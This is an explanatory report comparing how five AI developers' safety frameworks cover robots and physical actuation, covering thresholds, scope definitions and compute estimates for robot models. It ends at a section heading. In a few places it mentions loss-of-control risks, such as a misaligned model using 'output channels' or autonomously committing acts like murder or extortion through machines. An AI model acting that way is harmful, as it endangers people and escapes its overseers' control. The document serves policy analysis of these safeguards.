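# How frontier AI developers' safety frameworks treat robots and physical actuation

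## Safety frameworks, robot models and the ways an AI model can move things

A safety framework is a document that describes how an AI developer finds, tests for and limits severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok) each publish one. Most of the dangers in these documents come from text or code, such as advice on making a pathogen or a program that breaks into a power company's network. But AI models can now also steer robots, drones and laboratory machines. Physical actuation means that an AI model's output causes such a machine to move or act. Whether a framework covers physical actuation depends as much on its definitions and thresholds as on whether it uses the word "robot".

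METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI released a trial version of its Preparedness Framework soon after. Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies promised to publish a framework by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, and four more signed later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, lists Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories that had not.

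### How a framework works

*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, is the industry's own account of how safety frameworks work. The central "if-then" rule is that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer adds certain protections before going further. To apply this rule, the developer names a threat, sets a capability threshold, tests the model, adds safeguards and decides whether to release the model. Biological weapons are a convenient example because nearly every framework includes them.

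To identify threats, analysts may start from a catastrophe, such as the release of a pathogen, and work back to what a model could contribute. Or they may start from something the model does well and ask how someone might misuse it. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: the model adds danger beyond what existing tools such as search engines offer, the harm would be severe and widespread, there is a credible way it could happen, and it could be immediate or irreversible. There is no agreed figure for "severe". The Forum mentions tens of billions of dollars in economic damage, and points to the UK's National Risk Register, under which an event counts as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The least harm that counts under a framework is its severity bar, and a single factory accident would fall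 far below a bar set at these levels.

A capability threshold describes the threat in terms a developer can test. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which METR reproduces, when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A novice here is anyone with a basic technical background. OpenAI compares what that person can do with the model to what they could have done with the tools of 2021, and the difference is called uplift.

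Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes testing in unusual detail. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside Google. It runs "early warning evaluations" built around specific threat scenarios, and it gives the model extra software and computing power, because outsiders will build systems around the model that might be more capable than the model alone. The company sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level, the point at which severe harm becomes possible, so that a model does not reach that level between rounds of testing. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. A later version of the same model gets a full new assessment only if its abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for releasing it.

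If a model reaches a threshold, the developer adds two kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering. Deployment measures limit what users can get from the model, for example by training it to refuse some requests, monitoring conversations or checking who the customer is. The developer then judges the remaining risk. For a model at a Critical Capability Level, Google DeepMind supports that judgement with a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

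The level of risk that counts as acceptable depends a good deal on the baseline. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline from 2021. Google DeepMind also considers what other publicly available models can already do, and if they are just as capable and poorly protected, it treats the danger added by its own release as low. The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with both approaches. A fixed baseline could hold back a careful developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards, and a moving one can lead to "risk creep", a gradual rise in risk as each release adds a little.

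When a model reaches none of the levels, Google DeepMind deems it acceptable for further development and release because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This matters a great deal for robots, because the reasoning works only for harms that some level describes. A model could be very good at something dangerous and still pass if no threshold covers that ability. Google DeepMind keeps looking for further risk areas and reviews the framework at least once a year, but until it adds an area, there is no threshold there to trigger the safeguards.

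Companies also differ in how firmly they bind themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which developers with the weakest protections set the pace if one developer pauses while others carry on. The company therefore does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unless others do too, but it says it may pause development whether or not the policy requires it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. He announced it in an essay rather than in a new version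 of the policy.

### The documents in force, and the two reasons for writing one

Every framework was voluntary until 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026). The law requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Some companies now keep one document for their own policy and another for the regulator.

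Anthropic separates its voluntary commitments from its legal compliance most sharply. When it published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it explained that the framework is for complying with SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. By July 2026, according to Anthropic's summary of its commitments, the thresholds in the voluntary policy covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework also covered cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. In the voluntary policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense, for harms such as threats to human existence, and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents.

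OpenAI has a similar pair of documents. OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit the California law and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, while the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Meta's main document is its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which currently concentrates on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. Meta announced it in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as a more rigorous successor to its earlier Frontier AI Framework. xAI has also replaced an older text, the Risk Management Framework that METR indexed in 2025.

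These are the documents in force in early December 2026:

| Company | Document | Version and date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, 8 July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | First published December 2025 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, 15 April 2025 |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Version 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
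| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | Version 2, 7 April 2026 |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 |

The dates matter because a quotation can become outdated within weeks. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

### Four routes from model to motion

The most direct way for an AI model to move things is through a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. For example, when someone tells a kitchen robot to put a cup in the sink, the model uses the current image to produce numbers for the next small movement, such as how far to move the gripper forward and down and whether to close it. The robot's motors carry out the movement, the camera supplies a new image, and the cycle repeats until the cup is in the sink. The ability to pick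 up cups is part of the model itself rather than a separate program.

A general-purpose model can move a robot without producing the movements itself. The robot's maker supplies a list of functions, such as "go to", "grasp" and "release", and the model chooses which to call and in what order. To bring a blue box to bay four, a warehouse robot's model might call "go to" with the shelf's position, then "grasp", then "go to" with the bay's position. Conventional software handles the balance and steering. The model can do only what the functions allow, but it can still send a heavy machine to the wrong place at the wrong time.

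Models also write control code. A farmer who wants a drone to survey a field can ask for a program that flies it back and forth in strips, and then load that program onto the drone. The drone may fly a week later, with no model running. This makes misuse difficult to detect by monitoring the conversation, which contains only the code, because much the same code could be used for a harmless survey or for following a person.

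The last route is through laboratory or industrial equipment. A general model sends instructions to machines that already accept commands from a computer, such as a liquid dispenser, an incubator or a valve in a chemical plant, then reads the results and decides what to run next. The equipment doesn't have to look like a robot. METR raises the possibility of a model that makes a biological threat on its own by using a cloud laboratory, a facility that customers operate over the internet. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for biology includes a related case, a model that can be connected to tools and equipment to complete the whole production of a biological threat without human intervention.

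Real systems can combine these routes, such as when a general model plans a task and a vision-language-action model carries out each step. In all four routes, the model's output makes the machine move. If a person instead reads a model's advice and builds a weapon by hand, that is uplift, which the frameworks have covered from the start.

### Capability and affordance

A general model has the same capabilities in a chat window as it does with a robot arm attached, but its affordances differ. Affordances are what someone has given the model access to, such as a tool, a network or the arm. Google DeepMind lists capabilities and affordances separately among the factors it considers when looking for risks, but it defines its Critical Capability Levels as the smallest set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm.

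A developer tests a model before release, and a customer may attach a robot arm afterwards. A framework based only on capabilities can cover this case if its tests include the relevant equipment or a good simulation of it. Otherwise the model's skill with the arm may go unmeasured. Some thresholds take access into account. OpenAI's "Critical" case for biology presupposes laboratory equipment. Anthropic heads its column "capability or usage threshold", and its entry on misaligned AI applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A developer could therefore write a threshold about access to machines in the same format.

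### Which of the five companies work on robots

Google DeepMind builds robot models. Its Gemini Robotics family, introduced in 2025, includes a vision-language-action model. Meta has developed V-JEPA 2, a world model, which learns to predict how a physical scene will change. In TechTarget's coverage, a Gartner analyst named autonomous vehicles, drones and robots as applications for this kind of AI. According to AI Tool Briefing's *Meta's ARI Acquisition* (2026), Meta also bought the start-up Assured Robot Intelligence on 1 May 2026 and moved its founding team into Meta Superintelligence Labs. AI Tool Briefing is a trade newsletter, so it is a weaker source than an announcement from Meta. Anthropic supplies a general model that customers can connect to machines, and its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) added controls for cases in which Claude takes physical actions autonomously. OpenAI and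 xAI also sell access to general models, which robot makers can use for planning or writing control code.

Anthropic's new controls are not part of its safety framework. Its *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, and Anthropic can suspend customers who break it. A safety framework instead covers the developer's own decisions about training, protecting and releasing a model. A company can therefore have rules about robots even if its safety framework has none.

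### Five checks

To find out whether a framework covers physical actuation, a reader can make five checks:

1. Wording: search the document for robots, drones, vehicles, laboratory equipment and physical action, and see whether each passage commits the developer to anything or merely gives an example.
2. Scope: read the scope definition, the clause that decides which models the framework applies to, and work out whether a specialised robot model meets it.
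3. Thresholds: take a concrete accident or attack involving a machine and see whether any capability threshold would catch the model responsible, and whether the harm would reach the severity bar.
4. Law: compare the framework with the laws that apply to the developer, which may require it to consider physical harm that its voluntary policy leaves out.
5. Practice: look at what the company tested before it released a model that can control machines, and at the rules it sets for customers.

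## What the five companies' documents say about robots

A word search is the quickest of the five checks, but it can't show on its own whether a framework covers physical actuation. Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks mention robots, but not in passages that require the companies to test how well a model controls a machine. The frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI don't mention robots, but OpenAI's has a threshold that a model could reach by running laboratory equipment.

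### Confirming the version

Old versions stay online after a company replaces them, and a search engine may list one first. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, doesn't mention robots, because Anthropic only added the word "robotics" in version 3.0. Titles also change, so searching for Meta's old title, the Frontier AI Framework, can lead to the wrong text.

Most of the documents have a date on the cover and a list of changes at the back. Anthropic promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what changed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has no date or version number in its text. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is dated, and OpenAI promises in it to review the document at least once a year. A review need not produce a new version, so the framework may still be in force despite its 2025 date.

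Google DeepMind and Meta have both promised to review their frameworks at least once a year, so the next reviews of their April 2026 versions are due by April 2027.

### Choosing the words

Nine words cover most of the ways a framework might refer to machines: robot, embodied, physical, actuation, drone, vehicle, equipment, modality and affordance. Searching for "equipment" finds mentions of laboratory and industrial devices, and searching for "affordance" finds passages about what a model has access to. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images or robot movements, so a company can include robot control by using that word alone.

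Searching for the start of a word works better than searching for the whole word. A search for "robot" also finds "robotic" and "robotics". A search for "modality" misses the most important sentence in Meta's document, which uses "modalities", but "modalit" finds both forms. Some PDFs also split long words across lines, as OpenAI's does in its threshold tables, which can make a search for the whole word fail.

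Each hit needs to be read in context. A sentence that begins "we will" is a commitment in a table of thresholds, but may not be one in a list of examples or under a heading for future work. It also matters whether the model or a person following its advice does the physical work described in the passage.

### How a word search misleads

Some search hits have nothing to do with robots. In robotics, "embodied" describes AI that has a body, but xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) uses the word for models "embodied in agentic harnesses", software that lets a model plan and use tools. "Physical" often refers to buildings. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic used it for site security, such as visitor logs at its offices.

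A search can also miss relevant passages, which is a worse mistake because a reader who finds no hits may stop there. Several relevant passages in OpenAI's documents contain none of the nine words. In its cybersecurity category, OpenAI warns that a model able to break into all kinds of software could lead to catastrophe through the hacking of "military or industrial systems", which can include machines that move. One of its safeguards against a misaligned model is to show that the model lacks access to the "output channels" it would need to cause harm. A robot arm is an output channel in the ordinary sense, although OpenAI's examples are internet access, credentials and file systems.

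OpenAI's governance framework uses a definition of loss of control that includes autonomous conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. OpenAI doesn't specify whether the model would cause a death through a machine, a hacked computer or a person it had persuaded.

### The results

These are the results for six documents, counting the main text but not the change logs:

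| Document | Names robots? | Hits | What the passages do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Yes, once | robotics 1 | Gives robotics as an example of a research field that AI might automate; limits current testing to AI research |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | No | equipment 3, physical 2 | One hit describes a model connected to laboratory equipment, as part of a threshold |
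| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No | equipment 3, physical 2 | Repeats the laboratory case |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | No | affordances 2, modality 1 | General references only |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2 | Yes, four times | robot- 4, drone 3, embodied 1, physical 15, modalities 2, affordances 2 | Gives robotics control as an example of a change that may call for a new report; describes an emerging risk outside the current commitments |
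| xAI, Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | No | affordances 2, embodied 1 | General references, and one false hit |

"Actuation" and "vehicle" appear in none of them. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework needs a search of its own.

### Anthropic: robotics as a field of research

Anthropic mentions robotics in a capability threshold it calls "Automated R&D in key domains". A model reaches this threshold when it can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples of these fields are "energy, robotics, weapons development, and AI itself".

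The danger this clause describes is the speed of invention. For example, a model could do several years' worth of robotics research in a month, allowing one country to build a large force of capable machines before any other could respond. The clause doesn't describe a model that steers a forklift into a warehouse worker. A model could reach the threshold without ever being connected to a robot, by producing designs that people then build.

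Anthropic then narrows the clause by saying that, for now, its evaluations focus on AI research. Its reasons are that this work probably suits the current strengths of AI systems, that it is easier to assess than work in other fields, and that automating it could by itself make all the other threats develop very quickly.

The third reason is the most important. If models master AI research before robotics research, a test of their AI research ability gives early warning of their robotics research ability. That order is plausible because a lot of AI research takes place entirely on computers, while robotics teams also have to build and test hardware. But the policy contains no separate warning sign for robotics in case the order is different.

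Anthropic's criteria for reaching the threshold are also about AI research. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is that the pace of AI progress roughly doubles, probably because of automated AI research. The company says in the change log for version 3.4 that the threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems greatly speed up the development of better AI systems. Robotics remains on the list of examples, but neither criterion measures it.

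At this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security projects, thorough logs of its own AI development, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour and tougher attempts to break its own protections. These could all reduce the risk that someone steals or misuses a model that is very good at robotics research. But Anthropic doesn't mention machines in these plans either, and none of the safeguards limits what equipment a model can operate.

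Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Each report has to cover at least the threats in the policy's table and give the evidence about relevant capabilities. If Anthropic begins to test for automated robotics research, the results should appear in these reports.

### Meta: robots as something a model controls

Meta names robots in the sense that matters most for physical actuation, as machines that a model operates. It does so in two places.

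The first is in the rules for preparedness reports, in which Meta publishes its risk assessment, test results and reasons for releasing a model. Meta promises a report for each frontier release and lists the circumstances that call for one, including significant changes to a model it has already released. One of its examples of such a change is "new input or output modalities (e.g., vision, audio, speech, robotics control)".

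Meta promises to report that a model has gained the ability to control a robot only if the change would "materially increase capabilities in preparedness-relevant domains". Meta doesn't define those domains, though the natural reading is the three risk areas that the framework currently covers. Meta also qualifies the examples with "to the extent applicable" and the whole list with "as appropriate".

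If Meta updates an existing model so that it can steer a delivery robot, this clause doesn't call for a new report as long as the update doesn't improve the model's ability to hack computers, help make weapons or escape human control. That holds even if the robot could run someone over. The clause probably does call for a new report if the update lets the model operate laboratory machines that could produce a pathogen. If a modification isn't material, the modified model keeps the original's risk rating and needs no new report.

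The second place is an entry on physical autonomy, Meta's name for the risk that AI operating physical systems causes large-scale death, injury or damage. This entry contains all three uses of "drone" and three of the four uses of "robot" words: "distributed robotic systems", "embodied robotic systems" and "robotic platforms". None of the other four companies discusses robots at nearly this length. But the entry is in a section on emerging outcomes, which Meta says it can't include in the framework because methods of testing for them are too undeveloped. The entry therefore doesn't commit Meta to run a test or hold back a model.

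Two of Meta's more general passages could also apply to robots. Early in the development of each frontier model, Meta outlines the modalities the model will support and compares it with similar models. A plan for the model to produce robot movements should appear at this stage. Meta also promises to update a report when a change in circumstances materially alters its earlier risk assessment, for instance when it deploys a model "with more affordances" than before. Access to a robot would be an affordance in the ordinary sense of the word, but Meta's example is the move from a closed deployment to an open release, in which anyone can download the model.

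### OpenAI: laboratory equipment

The same search terms appear in OpenAI's two documents, but mostly in passages that aren't about robots. In the Preparedness Framework, two of the three uses of "equipment" and one of the two uses of "physical" come from a passage about nuclear weapons. OpenAI says there that anyone building one faces legal controls and physical barriers, such as obtaining fissile material and specialised equipment. The other use of "physical" concerns data centre security.

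The remaining hit, and the important one, is in the "Critical" threshold for biology, which includes a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment" to make a biological threat unaided. In the nuclear passage, the difficulty of physical work protects people. A model that met the biology threshold would remove that protection by doing the physical work itself.

This passage describes physical actuation without using the term, and it is the only one in the six documents that makes the control of equipment part of a capability threshold. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough. This commitment is much firmer than any Anthropic or Meta makes about robots, but it applies only to biological threats. A model that could run a chemical plant or a fleet of trucks just as skilfully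 would not meet OpenAI's description.

OpenAI's description of its testing covers less physical activity than the threshold does. For example, it says its biological evaluations measure how well a model gives useful information to someone making a weapon and how well it works directly with relevant tools. The tool use it mentions is ordering materials over the internet, which doesn't test the skills needed to operate an incubator or a liquid dispenser. OpenAI lists studies in biological laboratories among the methods it may use for closer investigation, though.

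OpenAI's governance framework repeats the nuclear passage almost word for word and puts the laboratory case in the highest of its three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. For that tier, it adds the example of a model that autonomously carries out the full process from design and acquisition to production and deployment. The framework's second use of "physical" is again about security, this time for the buildings that house OpenAI's computers.

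### Google DeepMind and xAI: general terms only

Google DeepMind builds the Gemini Robotics models, but its framework doesn't mention robots or use the word "physical". Some of the framework's general terms could cover robots. Google DeepMind considers affordances, among other factors, when it looks for risks, and it names "limiting affordances" as a possible safeguard for models that reach its thresholds for AI research and misalignment. For a model that controls machines, this could mean cutting off its access to them, although the company gives no such example.

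To decide whether a new version of a model has changed enough to need a full assessment, Google DeepMind looks at characteristics such as its origin, size, modality and scores on general benchmarks. A version that gained the ability to produce robot movements would differ in modality, so the change might well attract attention. But a new modality would not be enough on its own to require a full assessment.

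xAI mentions affordances twice, once among the things it considers when it identifies risks and once among the things its evaluations assess. The passage most relevant to robots contains none of the nine words. xAI lists events that may lead it to run smaller evaluations between its yearly full assessments, and one of them is that "the model's use or integrations into xAI's systems materially increase risk".

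Putting Grok in charge of a machine could be an integration of this kind, but xAI writes that it "may" run these evaluations, which doesn't commit it to running them. The passage also refers to xAI's own systems. If another company builds Grok into a warehouse robot, the robot is that company's system. xAI might still react, because the list also includes any reason to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has materially changed, but that decision would be left to xAI's judgement.

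OpenAI's governance framework uses almost the same words about integrations, but with a firmer verb. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI "will" update its report on a model, as appropriate, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the model's risks. The framework lists integration into OpenAI's systems as one example. Both companies drew on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI for these documents, which may explain the similar wording.

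### When the mentions appeared

OpenAI's laboratory case, the oldest of these passages, has been in the Preparedness Framework since at least version 2 (April 2025). The passages that name robots are all from 2026.

Anthropic published its policy first. In version 2.2, which applied until February 2026, the only research thresholds were for AI research. One was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, "remote-only" researcher at the company, a job that by definition involves no hands-on work with machines. When Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024, it noted that the ability to automate AI research could be an early warning of automated research in other fields, but it didn't name any.

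Anthropic named them in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, and kept the list unchanged in version 3.1, on 2 April. In version 3.4, the list differs only by a comma after "weapons development". Anthropic has changed the test for the threshold much more. Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 introduced the criteria based on replacing staff and doubling the pace of progress, and version 3.4 tightened the second of these. All of these versions of the test measure only AI research.

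Meta's mentions are in its version of 7 April 2026, six weeks after Anthropic's. Meta writes in the introduction that it identifies the emerging outcomes "in this version", which suggests that the entry on physical autonomy was new.

Google DeepMind also changed its wording that month, though the new wording does not name robots. Version 3.0, from September 2025, did not mention affordances in its description of how the company identifies risks. Its checks on later versions of a model covered areas such as coding, reasoning and the number of languages the model could handle. Version 3.1 added affordances to the description and modality to the checks. The company therefore now considers new kinds of output, including robot movement, when it decides whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment.

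## Whether a robot model falls within the documents' scope

A capability threshold applies only to models that the framework covers. Suppose a company had a threshold for models that can make a forklift injure people, but applied its framework only to general-purpose models above a certain size. A small model that only drives forklifts could reach that threshold, but the company would not have promised to test it. The five companies define the scope of their frameworks in quite different ways.

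### The five definitions

Google DeepMind applies its framework to frontier models, which it defines in a glossary new to version 3.1. A frontier model is trained on a large data set, shows "significant generality", can do a wide range of distinct tasks and has "high-impact capabilities", a term the EU's AI Act also uses. Its general reasoning and agentic abilities must also approach or exceed those of other Google models. The definition contains no figure for computing power.

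A specialised robot model could easily fail this test. A model that folds laundry better than any other machine but can't write a program or follow a legal argument is far behind Gemini in general reasoning. Because the comparison is with Google's other models, the threshold also rises each time Google builds a stronger one.

Google DeepMind doesn't say how near is near enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability, and that reliance matters here. The post also welcomes the fact that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, hasn't written a separate compliance framework. For robot models this is a drawback, because no second document with a different scope can cover a model that the first one misses.

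Meta starts from a "highly capable general-purpose generative AI model" that is new or substantially modified and that Meta is developing for deployment. The model must then meet one of two criteria:

- **Ability:** it is reasonably likely to be more capable in one of the framework's risk areas than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models. It also qualifies if it is likely to match or exceed a model that Meta has already judged could substantially contribute to a catastrophe without safeguards.
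- **Compute:** Meta trained it with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, or whatever other threshold evolving standards or industry practice may set.

The risk areas are chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, so skill with a robot arm doesn't help a model meet the ability criterion. Some of Meta's work on the physical world may be out of scope regardless of either criterion. Meta described the original V-JEPA, the predecessor of its world model V-JEPA 2, as non-generative because it predicts an abstract summary of a scene rather than the image itself. A model of that kind isn't "generative AI" on the plain wording.

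Anthropic defines scope most broadly. It promises that each Risk Report will cover every model publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, regardless of the model's size or how general its abilities are. If Anthropic released a small version of Claude that only steered robots, the next report would have to include it.

Anthropic covers fewer of the models it uses internally. An internal model is in scope if it could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those in an earlier report. A model that ran robots in Anthropic's own laboratory would probably be out of scope. It is unclear whether a private version for a single robot manufacturer would be covered, because it may not count as "publicly deployed".

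Anthropic's regular report might not cover a robot model in much detail, because the company expects to analyse similar models together. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis between reports only if a model goes well beyond earlier ones in ways that bear on the threats it lists. The company would therefore usually cover a robot version of Claude in the next regular report, which could be six months away.

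OpenAI's governance framework covers frontier models as California law defines them and general-purpose models with systemic risk as EU law defines them. Under California's SB 53, a frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer as posing systemic risk.

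The Preparedness Framework has a different scope, which OpenAI says doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. It applies to new or updated deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards don't address. A small robot model that could run a biology laboratory unaided might therefore fall under the Preparedness Framework but not the governance framework, while a small model that drove forklifts would fall under neither.

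This could change soon. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI was still using the existing framework two weeks later, when its *Path to Astra* classed the Astra model as the first to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

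xAI (2026) applies its framework to "xAI's frontier AI models, such as Grok". It gives no definition of "frontier", no compute figure and no comparison with other models. Grok is clearly in scope. Whether a specialised robot model would be in scope depends on what xAI means by the word, although a narrow reading wouldn't free the company from legal duties that apply to the same model.

### How much compute a robot model takes

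Two of the five companies, Meta and OpenAI, use compute thresholds, so it helps to know how close a robot model comes to them. Companies rarely publish the number of operations, but anyone can estimate it from the hours the chips ran.

OpenVLA is a useful example because its developers published these details. It is an open vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which researchers at Stanford and other institutions released in 2024. They trained it for 14 days on 64 Nvidia A100 chips, or about 21,500 chip-hours in total. The calculation has five steps:

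1. **Convert the time to seconds.** 21,500 hours × 3,600 = 7.74 × 10^7 chip-seconds.
2. **Multiply by the chip's top speed.** An A100 can perform 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit format common in training. That gives 2.4 × 10^22 operations.
3. **Allow for idle time.** Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of their top speed, a reasonable assumption for large training runs, the robot training took about 9.7 × 10^21 operations.
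4. **Add the base model.** OpenVLA's language abilities come from Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters that learned from 2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22.
5. **Add the two together.** The total is about 9.4 × 10^22 operations.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is about 100 times higher than this, and the threshold of 10^26 that California and Meta use is about 1,000 times higher. At the same speed, the 64 chips would take about 40 years to perform 10^25 operations.

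The estimate is rough, but refining it wouldn't change the conclusion. It leaves out the parts of OpenVLA that process images and the training that joined them to Llama 2. Even if these tripled the total, it would still be about one thirty-fifth of the EU's threshold. Assuming in step 3 that the chips ran at full speed would raise the total by only about 15%.

Newer models use more compute. Nvidia reported using roughly 50,000 chip-hours on its faster H100s to train GR00T N1, a 2025 model for humanoid robots. The same method gives an estimate of about 7 × 10^22 operations for that training, not counting the base model's training. That is seven times as many as OpenVLA's robot training used, but less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold.

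Compute thresholds are a rough measure of general ability, since models that take more compute to train tend to be better at most things. They are a poor measure of how much damage a model could do through a machine, because a model that drives a ten-tonne truck may take far less compute to train than a chatbot.

By the same calculation, about 90% of OpenVLA's compute came from its base model. Applying the same robot training to a base model already trained with 10^26 operations would add about 0.01% to the total. The resulting robot model would exceed both thresholds because of the compute used to train its base model.

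### Robot models made from frontier models

Google DeepMind built the first Gemini Robotics model, from March 2025, on Gemini 2.0. For a model like this, scope depends mainly on whether it counts as a new model or as a version of the model it was built on.

Google DeepMind treats two versions as the same model if their base capabilities "stem primarily from the same foundational training run". A robot model fine-tuned from Gemini gets its understanding of language, objects and instructions from Gemini's original training, and its control of a gripper from robot data. The framework doesn't define "base capabilities", but the term most naturally includes that broad understanding and excludes gripper control. On that reading, the robot model would be a version of Gemini and would fall within the framework's scope if Gemini does.

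That doesn't guarantee the robot model a full assessment of its own. Google DeepMind requires one before a later version's external release only if the version meets both parts of a test for material capability change:

1. The version has meaningful new capabilities, or performs materially better.
2. Google DeepMind believes that this change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

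A version of Gemini that has learned to fold laundry meets the first part, because its parent model couldn't control a robot's hands. It fails the second, because Google DeepMind accepted the parent model's risks on the basis of tests and safeguards for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment, and folding laundry has no bearing on any of these. A version that could operate laboratory equipment might meet both parts, because that ability could bring it closer to the threshold for biological weapons.

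Google DeepMind may also skip the full assessment for low-risk external deployments, such as a release to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers consider the remaining risk acceptable. This exception matters for robots because developers often release robot models to a few hardware partners first. Google first offered Gemini Robotics-ER, a related model for spatial reasoning and planning, to selected testers.

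Google DeepMind says it may also apply its test for material capability change to models that aren't at the frontier, to see whether they need a full assessment. This could bring a robot model trained separately from Gemini into scope, but Google DeepMind hasn't promised to apply the test to one.

Under Meta's inheritance rule, a model with non-material modifications keeps the original model's risk rating and needs at least equivalent safeguards. The rule refers to modifications that increase a model's abilities in "preparedness-relevant domains". Read literally, it does not cover a modification that only teaches a model to stack shelves. The sensible reading is that such a model also keeps the original's rating, since nothing relevant to the rating has changed.

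Meta's new-modality trigger, the clause that mentions robotics control, is an exception to inheritance. It requires both a material increase in preparedness-relevant abilities and a release, which can be closed (widely available in Meta's own products) or open (with the model's weights released). A pilot with a few vetted robot makers would not meet the release condition, because Meta classes that as a "limited deployment". Meta may also publish a report after a substantial increase in compute over the last version that had one, but robot training on OpenVLA's scale would add almost nothing to a frontier model's total.

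OpenAI's governance framework has no inheritance rule, but OpenAI's promise to update reports on models subject to the EU's AI Act covers further training. One example it gives of what could undermine the case for accepting a model's risks is a material change in capabilities through post-training. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer.

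xAI makes evaluation a condition of releasing its models for public use, so a robot version of Grok would need one before a public release. It need not be a full assessment, because xAI promises those only once a year and lists the release of an updated model among the events that may lead to a smaller evaluation. Anthropic doesn't need a rule for modified models that it releases publicly, because every such model is in scope anyway.

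### How the laws count fine-tuning

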